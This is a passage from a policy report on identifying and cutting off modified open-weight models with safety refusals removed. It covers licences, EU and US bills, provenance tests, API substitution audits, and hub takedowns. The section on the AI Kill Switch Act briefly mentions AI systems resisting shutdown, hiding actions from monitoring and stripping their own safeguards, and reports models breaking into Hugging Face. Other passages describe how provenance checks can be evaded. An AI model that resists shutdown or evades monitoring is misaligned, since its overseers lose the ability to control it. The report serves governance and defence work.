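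Once a company counts as the provider of a general-purpose model, the Commission can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for failing to comply. If the hobbyist isn't a provider, the Commission can use these powers only against Alder's original maker, which has no control over Alder-Free. National authorities have a broader power to order companies in the supply chain to fix, withdraw or recall AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, within at most 15 working days. If the risk is serious and no other measure works, they can also use product safety law to make an online service take down a listing or restrict access to it.

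This last power is the most likely to apply to a hub or an app store, but it covers AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component of a system rather than a system. A national authority could probably act against a companion app built on Alder-Free, but it would have a much weaker case against the model file alone on a hub.

### What the original model's licence allows

The maker of the original model may have rights of its own under the licence, but licences for open-weight models vary widely. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which sets almost no conditions, so a modifier has little to breach. Meta's Llama licences let the company terminate them for a breach, after which the user must delete the model, and its more recent usage policies also forbid removing safety measures. Meta therefore has a much better claim against someone who removes the safety measures from a recent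 Llama model than DeepSeek has against someone who does the same to R1.

The licence for BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022, reserves the more unusual right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", use that breaks the licence. The OpenRAIL licence for Stable Diffusion, an image model, contains the same clause. Both licences also list prohibited uses, and anyone who distributes a modified version of either model must pass the list on.

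The remote clause has little effect on a downloaded file. BLOOM doesn't contact BigScience when it runs, so BigScience can't switch it off. The clause might help with a hosted copy, because BigScience could cite it when asking the host to stop. But the list covers what people do with a model, and removing refusals isn't on it. BigScience would usually have to show misuse or that the modifier had dropped the list.

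Enforcing a licence against someone who never agreed to it probably depends on copyright, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about a computer-generated picture. A computer sets the weights during training, so they may have no human author. Makers can reply that people chose the data, the design and the training method.

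If copyright protects weights, the maker can send an American hub a takedown notice about an uploader it has never dealt with. The hub has a strong incentive to comply, since ignoring a valid notice can expose it to liability. If copyright doesn't protect weights, the licence is at most a contract, and someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to it.

A copyright notice can work even though it is unsettled whether model makers own a copyright in their weights. In March 2023, after the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked, Meta sent a copyright notice to the code-hosting site GitHub about a tool for downloading them. GitHub took the tool down without a court having to decide whether Meta owned the copyright. This makes notices convenient for model makers and easy to abuse.

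### American bills on distilled models

Even a strong copyright in weights might not help the original maker against a distilled model, which may contain none of the original weights. The maker can still claim that whoever collected its model's outputs broke its terms of service, but a hub that later hosts the distilled model never agreed to those terms.

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would turn some of these breaches into grounds for federal sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April, as IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes, but Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November. As introduced, the bill protects closed models with American owners. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities to build or improve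 another model, if the extractor does any of the following:

- gets round technical, contractual or geographic access controls;
- uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- breaks terms that specifically prohibit using outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose from the pattern of queries, such as many accounts acting together or a burst of questions about one capability. The State Department would publish a list of foreign attackers. The Commerce Department and other agencies would consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, and the president could freeze their American assets. The BLADE Act, a Senate bill that Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) described in August, would also combine a public list with export controls and financial sanctions.

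The breach-of-terms test has drawn the most criticism. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a news report from Taipei, describes the objection that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. Critics would prefer to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against everyone it lists, so that it doesn't just take AI companies' word. Publishing the evidence seems right, especially when the accuser and the accused are competitors.

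The model theft bill, as introduced, doesn't require hubs to remove distilled models. Asset-freezing sanctions would stop an American hub from dealing with the sanctioned company, but might not require the hub to delete copies that other people had uploaded. The emergency powers law behind such sanctions exempts "informational materials", and published weights might qualify.

Putting a company on the Entity List would probably change even less. Zhipu is already on it, and Hugging Face was still hosting modified versions of its GLM-5.3 model in October. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July a White House official accused Moonshot AI of covertly training its Kimi K3 model on Fable's outputs. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese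 open-weight model company on the Entity List over distillation.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a much narrower power to revoke access than its name suggests. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model running, cut off particular users or shut the model down completely. After certain serious incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

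The bill covers a company only if it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, offers the system to others through an API or a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company doesn't have to have developed the model, so a very large inference provider running someone else's open-weight model could qualify. The bill would exclude the hobbyist, the hub that only stores Alder-Free, and nearly every small inference provider. Alder itself would be exempt because an eight-billion-weight model costs perhaps $1 million to $2 million to train.

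The incidents that trigger an order also fit stripped models poorly. They include an AI system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage also counts. The bill covers the removal of safety restrictions only where the AI system removes them itself. A criminal who deliberately uses a stripped model for an attack might not trigger an order, since the model would be doing what its operator intended. The Secretary could widen the bill's coverage by rule, and would have to consider how companies make model weights available.

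The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but it too is aimed at frontier developers. On 3 August, Steptoe listed both bills as having only been introduced. They will lapse if they haven't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The White House has already restricted new models without waiting for a statute, in its June 2026 order against two Anthropic models.

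### One stripped model in several countries

Suppose an American hub hosts Alder-Free, and an inference provider in Singapore runs it. A developer in Brazil builds the companion app on the provider's service and sells it through an app store in Australia. A user in Melbourne gets the app to write instructions for a terrorist attack, and a journalist publishes the story.

| Company | Best authority | What someone has to show | Main weakness |
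|---|---|---|---|
| American hub | Its own terms, backed by the Australian standard | The uploader failed to minimise the risk of misuse | Copies on other services stay up |
| Singaporean provider | Its own terms | Whatever the terms require | It may have little legal duty to act |
| Brazilian developer | The Australian standard | The app can produce such material and lacks adequate controls | Australia may struggle to collect a penalty abroad |
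| App store | Its agreement with the developer | The app broke the store's rules | The app may remain in other countries' stores |
| Alder's maker | The model's licence | Someone broke the licence | A permissive licence leaves almost nothing to enforce |

The app store can act fastest, and delisting the app would stop new installations in Australia. The inference provider could do more, because cutting off access to the model would stop the app working for everyone who already has it. But Australian law puts the least pressure on the provider. The regulator's best option may be to tell the provider what happened and hope that it enforces its own terms.

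The Melbourne user never visited the hub, so it isn't clear that the misuse triggers the hub's duty to act on a misused model. The uploader's duty to minimise risk is a better fit, since posting a model stripped of its refusals is hard to reconcile with that duty. The hub can also remove the file under its general terms without deciding whether either duty applies.

If the developer sold the app in Germany instead, the authorities there would have to show that it endangered health, safety or fundamental rights before ordering its withdrawal. A Chinese app store should refuse to list it for lack of registration. In California, AB 621 would apply only if the app existed mainly to make sexual deepfakes. The pending American bills wouldn't apply to any of the five companies, at least on these facts.

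## Identifying a modified system and its copies

A hub that has decided to remove Alder-Free still has to find every copy of it. The hobbyist's page is easy to find, but the compressed copy is under another account, and an inference provider may be running the model under a different name. The hub needs evidence that these models are Alder-Free or descend from it. Most identification methods provide that evidence, but checking whether the safeguards are missing takes a separate test of how the model behaves.

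### File hashes

Comparing file hashes is the method that takes the least computation. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string, and two different files practically never produce the same one. Once a hub has hashed a modified system's file, it can check every new upload against that hash with very little computation and practically no false alarms. Several hubs could also share a list of hashes.

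Hash matching finds only exact copies. Compressing the model, fine-tuning it a little more or saving it in another format gives it a new hash. In the 10a Labs survey, compressed copies of stripped models outnumbered the originals by more than two to one, and a list of the originals' hashes would have matched none of those copies. The hub can add a copy's hash only after it finds the copy, so hashes are mainly useful for blocking re-uploads of files the hub has already removed.

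### Names, tags and model cards

A hub can also search what uploaders write about their models. This takes almost no resources, and searching for labels such as "abliterated" currently finds thousands of stripped models. But the search's accuracy depends on uploaders' honesty, so it would probably fall as soon as a hub began removing models by name.

Most uploads come with a model card, a page that describes the model. Hugging Face's cards have a field for the parent model, but most uploaders leave it blank. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it.

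Popular models are better documented, but only slightly so on safety. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields, but only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy. Within the 500, models with more downloads were not better documented. Safety sections often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test. Few cards disclosed whether a model had been trained on another model's outputs, a gap the researchers call "hidden heritage".

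One proposal is a standard safety card that would list the models, synthetic data and AI feedback that shaped a model, explain its safety training, and report how it behaved under realistic misuse. The card could later carry a cryptographic signature, and hubs could copy its information automatically to each derivative model, since safety notices now tend to get lost when derivatives are made.

Developers write their own cards and can leave out whatever makes them look bad. Chae and colleagues concede this and suggest outside audits and checks by hubs. Making the parent field compulsory would also help. Honest uploaders, who are surely the majority, would fill it in correctly. If an uploader lied, the hub could check the entry and act on the false statement without having to prove that the model is dangerous. The hub would also have to compare the model with only one candidate parent instead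 of dozens, which would greatly reduce false alarms.

### Comparing weights

Weights are harder to disguise than names. If the hub has the file, it can compare its weights with those of possible parent models. Bin Adil and Aamir built a free tool that does this without downloading the whole model. For each large table of weights, it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers, always from the same positions in models of the same shape. For a model with seven billion weights, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes on a laptop.

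One of the tool's four measures is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional to each other and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of the open-weight model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines the four measures into a probability that one model descends from the other. It reports descent only at 0.90 or above and labels results between 0.50 and 0.90 inconclusive.

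In a test on real models whose makers had documented their origins, the tool found the right parent for all 13 and produced no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. The test was too small to rule out a false-match rate as high as about 2.8%. At that rate, a hub that compared two million models with one unrelated candidate each would get around 55,000 false matches.

A similarity score also means little until people know what unrelated models score. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of a Huawei model, Pangu Pro MoE, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied copying. People argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated pairs, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

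*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by calculating how often a match would occur by chance. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units whose order is arbitrary, so shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. Two models trained from different random starting weights would have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and measures how well their positions line up. Among 210 pairs of models, it identified all 69 related pairs, including a parent and a copy that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens.

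Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its weights without changing its behaviour, which defeats this test and most simple comparisons. Zhu and colleagues' second test realigns the units first. It no longer gives exact probabilities, but it still separated related from unrelated models and identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Heavy enough retraining could probably defeat any of these methods, but few hobbyists would accept the cost.

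A merged model needs different treatment because it has several parents. Suppose someone mixes two fine-tuned versions of Alder, *x*₁ and *x*₂. To a good approximation, the merged weights *y* satisfy

*y* − *x*₀ = *b*₁(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + *b*₂(*x*₂ − *x*₀),

where *x*₀ is Alder itself and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the proportions. Subtracting Alder matters because all the versions are nearly identical to it, and their differences from it are what tell them apart. Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on a merge whose creator had published the proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. They recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The method needs a list of candidate parents, however, and with the true parent missing it can give misleading proportions for more distant ancestors.

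Weight comparison may also fail to show a hub that a compressed model has been stripped of its refusals. The *modelDNA* tool misclassified one lightly fine-tuned model as a compressed copy because its weights were almost identical to its parent's (cosine similarity 0.9998). At 4 bits or fewer, the tool can't reliably distinguish light fine-tuning from the rounding errors of compression. Removing refusals can also change the weights very little, so a compressed Alder-Free might look just like a compressed Alder. Adding Alder-Free to the hub's list of candidates might not help, because the tool reports a tie when two related candidates score almost the same.

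Distilled models are invisible to all these methods, and Zhu and colleagues count a teacher and its student as independent.

### Comparing answers

An outsider who can only send requests to a model has to work from its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a provenance test for this situation. It compares the suspect with a candidate parent and with several unrelated models, called controls:

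1. The tester draws up a set of *T* short random prompts whose next token is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be a bad choice, since nearly every model continues with "be".
2. The tester sends every prompt to all the models and records the token that each considers most likely to come next.
3. The tester calculates *μ*, the share of prompts on which the suspect and the candidate parent agree, and *μᵢ*, the share on which the suspect and control *i* agree.
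4. For each control, a z-test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the candidate were no closer to the suspect than the control is.
5. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With *m* controls, the smallest must be no more than 0.05/*m*, the next no more than 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the candidate only if every p-value passes.

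The usual formula for step 4 is *z* = (*μ* − *μᵢ*) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*), where *p* is the average of the two shares. If the suspect agrees with Alder on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 310, *z* is about 5.1, far above the 1.64 needed to pass at 0.05. If it agreed with the closest control on 400, *z* would be only 0.9 and the tester couldn't conclude anything. The result therefore usually depends on the closest control.

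On two collections of over 600 models in total, the test was right 90% to 95% of the time when it reported descent, and it found 80% to 90% of the true parents. Using more prompts helped it find more parents but made its positive results slightly less reliable, because it began to pick up weaker similarities that did not come from descent. For example, two medical models can resemble each other because they were trained on similar material.

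The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of positive results were correct in the more varied collection. To test the hospital's model fairly, the tester would need other medical models as controls. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to evade the test, but a developer who knows how the test works could make the model's answers less like its parent's.

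Testing one suspect model against many possible parents also makes a false match more likely. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match, an unrelated model has about a 39% chance of matching at least one of 50 candidates. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, address this by testing all the candidates together. Their method checks whether any candidate is unusually close to the suspect. If so, it removes the closest one and repeats the test until none stands out, so it can find several ancestors. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both 96% of the time and returned 2.1 candidates on average. By default it uses 100,000 prompts, which is practical for someone who has the weights but could be expensive or conspicuous through a commercial API. The models in the trial had at most three billion weights, so the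 method's accuracy on much larger ones is less certain.

Compression seems to disguise a model's behaviour less than other changes do. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) reports that compressed versions of a reasoning model stayed closer to the original than fine-tuned or merged versions did. Several older tests performed poorly on reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

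Testers can also identify a distilled model from its answers. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a suspected teacher assigns unusually high probabilities to the student's answers, which requires an API that reveals probabilities. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test for when the teacher's maker has used a secret key to hide a statistical pattern in the teacher's outputs. A student trained on those outputs picks up traces of the pattern. The tester compares the student with the real key and many decoy keys to see where the real one ranks. With 99 decoys, the real key would rank first about 1% of the time for a model that wasn't trained on those outputs.

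### Fingerprints planted by the maker

A maker can prepare for disputes by planting a fingerprint in a model before release, typically by training it to give a peculiar answer to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can later test a suspected copy with one request and no access to the weights. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give the same answer by chance.

The main risk is that later changes erase the fingerprint. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning completely erased one older type of fingerprint and made another unreliable, while merging quickly removed both. *DNF* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning, detection fell to 0% for one method but was 100% for another that uses rare tokens. *ForgetMark* (2026) presents a fingerprint that resists merging but fades with repeated fine-tuning. Each paper promotes its own new method, and the method's developers chose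 the test conditions, so a maker should test a fingerprint against the changes that people actually make to its models.

Even a permanent fingerprint is of limited use for identifying Alder-Free. If Alder's maker plants one in Alder, every derivative may inherit it, including the hospital's model, so it would not distinguish Alder-Free from the others. The hobbyist has no reason to plant a separate one in Alder-Free. The secret prompt that triggers the fingerprint also loses much of its value once the maker reveals it to prove a case, because other developers can then train their models to ignore it.

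### Checking what an API serves

A gateway may need to know whether an inference provider is running the model it advertises. Providers have a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model, and one could also pass off Alder-Free as Alder. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used audits costing less than a dollar each to compare the answers of 31 commercial Llama services with those of Meta's published weights, and found that the answers of 11 services differed.

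Unofficial resellers appear to be worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing their suppliers. They tested 24 endpoints, the addresses where an API offers a particular model. Eleven failed a check that identifies a model by its characteristic answers, and another three deviated substantially. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API but about 37% through the resellers.

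Different answers don't prove that a provider has switched models, because it may have changed the settings or added standing instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) sets out a test that allows for this. The auditor sends 200 prompts to the API and scores the answers with its own copy of the advertised model. For each token, it calculates the surprisal, which is high when the copy gives that token a low probability. It subtracts the expected surprisal, adds up the differences over the answer and divides by the standard deviation. The resulting score, *z*, is near 0 for an answer that the advertised model could easily have written.

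The auditor then adjusts for temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. It chooses the temperature at which the sum of the 200 scores is closest to zero, which cancels out most differences that affect every answer alike. The test statistic, *K*, is the number of answers that still score above 3. The auditor simulates honest providers with 16 to 19 configurations. For each configuration, it finds the value of *K* that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, then uses the highest of these values as the threshold. An API fails if its *K* exceeds this threshold.

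The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When the researchers replaced 10% of answers with another model's, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the two models were closely related. In one setting, it never detected a 10% share of answers from the previous version of the same model, even with 400 requests.

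A stripped model is probably even closer to its original than that, at least on ordinary questions. Someone checking for Alder-Free should therefore include requests that Alder normally refuses, because the two models differ most on those. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so the test doesn't work for closed models.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test that needs only text and can often identify the substitute model. It asks the API for random numbers or strings, because each model's attempts at random output have distinctive patterns. In trials on pairs of models that it could tell apart well enough, IRIS caught a 30% substitution 85% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. But in a live comparison of providers offering the same model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which the researchers attribute to compression and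 differences in low-level software. A gateway that treated every such difference as fraud would therefore exclude most providers.

A dishonest provider can also recognise test questions and send only those to the real model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes combining evidence from many different questions, since the provider is unlikely to recognise them all. An auditor should also change the questions regularly.

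### Signed models and attested servers

The reverse approach is to identify approved models instead of searching for forbidden ones. A maker hashes each approved file and signs the hash with a private key that only it holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the file came from the maker and hasn't changed since. Checking a signature takes as little computation as checking a hash, and forging one is practically impossible without stealing the private key.

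Like a hash, a signature covers only the exact file. If Alder's maker signs Alder, that signature is not valid for the hospital's model, the laptop copy or Alder-Free. A missing signature shows only that the maker has not approved the file, not that the file is dangerous. The hobbyist can also sign Alder-Free with their own key, but that proves only who published it. A hub that requires signatures still has to decide whose to accept. If it accepts only those of large companies, it has adopted the approval rule with all its faults.

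Attestation is meant to show which file a distant server is running, which a signature on the file can't do. It works much like the check a banking app can use to confirm that nobody has altered a phone's system software. The server runs the model in a protected area of its processor. The hardware measures the software loaded there and signs the measurement with a key built into the chip. If the measurement includes the hash of the weights, a gateway can compare that hash with those of approved models before sending any requests.

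Hardware attestation would give much stronger evidence than a statistical test, but hardly anyone can use it yet. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed four major vendors in May and found that none offered attestation through its standard model API. The hardware already exists, and Ansari expects vendors could adapt it within two to three years. A mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer wouldn't require trust in the chip's maker, but it is probably five to ten years away. Ansari rates none of the reviewed mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the servers itself.

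Attestation also works only with providers that cooperate. A company that sells access to Alder-Free can decline to attest, or truthfully attest that it is running Alder-Free. A gateway could refuse all providers that don't attest, but for now that would exclude nearly all of them.

### Proof of descent and proof of missing safeguards

The hospital's model, the laptop copy and Alder-Free all descend from Alder, and a good provenance test should give the same result for all three. That result may be enough to support a licence claim or a rule against unapproved changes. To enforce a safeguards rule, a hub has to test the model's behaviour instead. It doesn't need to prove descent, since a model of unknown origin can fail the behaviour test too.

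Knowing the parent still helps, because the hub can compare the suspect's score with Alder's. The hub can also test Alder-Free thoroughly once and then only spot-check the copies it has traced to Alder-Free.

The hub should run these tests on the file itself where it can, because an API's answers also reflect the provider's filters and instructions. In the audit of unofficial resellers, Zhang and colleagues found that some services gave less harmful answers than the official API, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness.

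### False alarms among two million models

Even an accurate test produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a hub has 2 million models and 1% of them, or 20,000, break its rule. Its test catches 95% of violations and clears 99% of the other models. It correctly flags 19,000 models, but it also flags 19,800 of the 1,980,000 compliant ones, so more than half of the flagged models follow the rule.

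A second check of the flagged models removes nearly all the false alarms if it is as accurate as the first and fully independent of it, but it also clears some real violations by mistake.

| Procedure | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 19,000 | 19,800 | 49% | 1,000 |
| Two independent checks | 18,050 | 198 | 99% | 1,950 |
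| Two checks, with half the first check's false alarms repeated | 18,050 | 9,999 | 64% | 1,950 |

If a hub runs similar tests twice, the result is probably closer to the last row. A medical model that answers frank questions about overdoses may fail both times if both tests treat the subject as forbidden. To make the second check more independent, the hub could use different prompts and a different grader, preferably a person who knows the field. At half an hour each, reviewing the 38,800 flagged models would take 19,400 hours, or roughly ten years for one full-time reviewer.

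The rarer violations are, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. If the rule covered only the roughly 6,500 stripped models among Hugging Face's 3 million, the same test would correctly flag about 6,200 models and wrongly flag about 29,900, so only 17% of its flags would be right.

Names, user reports and matches with known stripped models are most useful for choosing which models a hub checks first. They are weak grounds for removal on their own. If half of a pool of 10,000 suspicious models break the rule, the same test flags 4,750 correctly and only 50 wrongly. However, a stripped model with a bland name and no complaints against it may never enter the pool.

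## Cutting access at hubs, gateways, app stores and agent marketplaces

Once a company has identified a modified system, the effect of refusing service depends on how much the system still needs from that company. A chatbot that sends every question to a provider's servers stops working when the provider cuts it off, while a model file stored on someone's laptop keeps working.

### How much a system depends on others

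A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory. The memory they take up, in gigabytes, is

*M* = *P* × *b* / 8,

where *P* is the number of weights in billions and *b* is the number of bits per weight. At 4 bits each, 35 billion weights take up 17.5 gigabytes. High-end consumer graphics cards have 24 or 32 gigabytes, so one card can hold the model and still have room for the conversation. At the same precision, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, or 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 44 of the larger cards.

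A determined group could run even the larger model without a host. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the cheapest complete machine the security company Dragos lists for running models in-house is Nvidia's DGX Spark, at $6,950. Each machine has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the model's weights would need 11 of them, which would cost about $76,000. A company or a well-funded criminal gang could afford that, but few hobbyists could.

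A user could keep the weights on a disk and have the computer read them as needed. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If the 2.8-trillion-weight model used 50 billion per token, the computer would have to read about 25 gigabytes each time. A fast consumer drive reads around 7 gigabytes a second, so a 500-token answer would take roughly half an hour. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would speed this up somewhat. That speed might be acceptable for a single question, but not for an agent that writes hundreds of thousands of tokens to finish a task.

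Most people therefore need a host to run the largest stripped models. They can use an inference provider, or rent a bare server from a cloud company and load the model onto it themselves. Eight data-centre processors with 192 gigabytes each have just enough memory. The cloud company can cut that customer off, but it usually knows only that someone is renting a machine. Some researchers want cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent computing power for advanced AI. Ansari notes that such checks suit training, where a few large customers book long jobs, better than inference, where software sends enormous numbers of small requests.

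Small models often depend on hosts too, because hosted services are convenient. Many of the image models used to "undress" people in photographs would run on a home computer. But the processing typically happens on cloud services, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit for AI Forensics by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026). The research firm Graphika counted over 24 million unique visitors to 34 such services in September 2023, a figure cited in *Video Deepfake Abuse* by Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025). Most of those visitors probably wouldn't have set up a model themselves.

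Two image generators released in 2022 show how a company can limit misuse when users depend on its service to run the model. OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 only through its own service, where it filtered requests and images and suspended suspicious accounts. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could easily disable. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people at scale, whereas modified versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making them. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had also filtered explicit images out of the training data. Still, OpenAI could act against misuse after release, an ability Stability AI mostly lost when it published the weights.

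Ansari finds that controls a platform applies from outside a language model can survive fine-tuning. Major commercial providers already have several such controls, including access permissions, limits on how fast each customer can send requests, and switches for suspending a running service.

### Model hubs

The mildest thing a hub can do is rank a model lower in its search results or leave it out of them. Fewer people will come across the model, but anyone with the link can still download it, and so can any program that already requests it by name.

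A hub can also attach conditions to a download, such as logging in, giving a name and accepting terms. This ends anonymous downloads and leaves a record. On Hugging Face, however, uploaders normally set the conditions and can decide who meets them, so the person who removed a model's refusals may also be the one vetting the people who want to download it. Conditions would be more effective if the hub set them and checked the information users gave.

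A hub that also runs the model can switch off the hosted version and leave the file available for download, which stops people who lack the hardware or skill to run it themselves. Disabling downloads goes further by also stopping people who could run it from getting it there. Keeping the page up with a short explanation is usually better than deleting it, because developers who rely on the model can then find out why it is unavailable. Existing copies and derivatives under other names keep working whichever of these the hub does.

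A hub's speed in acting matters more for large models because they take longer to download. At 100 megabits per second, an ordinary home connection, the 17.5-gigabyte model takes about 23 minutes to download and the 1.4-terabyte model about 31 hours. A hub that disables a very large stripped model on the day it appears will prevent most private copies. With a small model, it is probably too late to do that by the time anyone complains.

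Banning the account is the strongest step a hub can take alone. The uploader loses their followers and their other models, some of which may be harmless, so the hub should look through the account first. Hugging Face seems to ban accounts sparingly. Stokel-Walker found that the creator of the GLM-5.3 version it removed in October had kept their account. Transformer found that several prolific uploaders of models for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities had kept theirs too. Banned uploaders can open new accounts, but they have to rebuild an audience each time.

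### The audit of Hugging Face's image tools

Hugging Face hosts small web apps called Spaces. On 25 June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each. They used a language model to look for moderation in the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their output, and none checked the user's request or photo. The review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so about 15 had any check.

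They then tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest by default. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain six-word request to undress her. Seven complied, so those seven would have failed a safeguards test whether or not anyone had modified them. Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

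To measure demand, the researchers published image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded each request and returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests. About 790 were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. Around 53 targeted a minor. These figures count requests, and one person may have made several by rewording a request after getting an error. A language model sorted the requests, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. They regard the sexual share as a minimum because they hadn't advertised the tools for that purpose.

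The audit also suggests a milder response than deleting models. Stable Diffusion includes a function that checks finished pictures for explicit content, and the few Spaces with moderation typically used it. Hugging Face could require a similar check in every image-editing Space it hosts and suspend those without one. The underlying models would stay available for removing backgrounds and restoring old photographs.

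Refusing the underlying models would do much more damage. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, which is another large model hub, and an archive of its models. They found that the Wan 2.x family of video models accounted for 62% of hits for sexually explicit models, but also 41% of hits for ordinary ones. A hub could sensibly refuse the versions built for sexual deepfakes and keep the originals.

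Officials responded quickly to the audit. On 30 July, Senator Maggie Hassan, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive to ask how the company reviewed tools before they went online, how many it had removed, and how a victim could report one. She asked for answers by 20 August, but the company doesn't appear to have published any. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

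According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used, but said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. The company doesn't need a single filter for all 1.5 million Spaces, which may indeed be impossible because each has its own code. Someone could test the hundred most popular image editors by hand in about a day, at five minutes each, and the company could suspend those that fail until their developers fix them.

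In June the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make non-consensual sexual images or lack reasonable safeguards against making them. The ban was due to apply from 2 December if the member states' governments formally adopted it. Stan argues that a ban aimed at apps will miss the tools on Hugging Face. That seems right for bare model files, but a Space is a working product with an interface, so it probably counts as an AI system.

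### Shared blocklists between hubs

When one hub removes a model, people can move it to another. After payment processors pressured Civitai into banning models of real people, users re-uploaded thousands of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Many were presumably exact copies. If Civitai had given Hugging Face the files' hashes, Hugging Face could have blocked those copies automatically or at least sent them to a reviewer.

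Social media companies share hashes of terrorist images and videos through an industry group, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, and each company decides what to do when it finds a match. There doesn't seem to be a comparable shared list of hashes for model files. Running one would take little computing, since hubs commonly hash large files when they store them.

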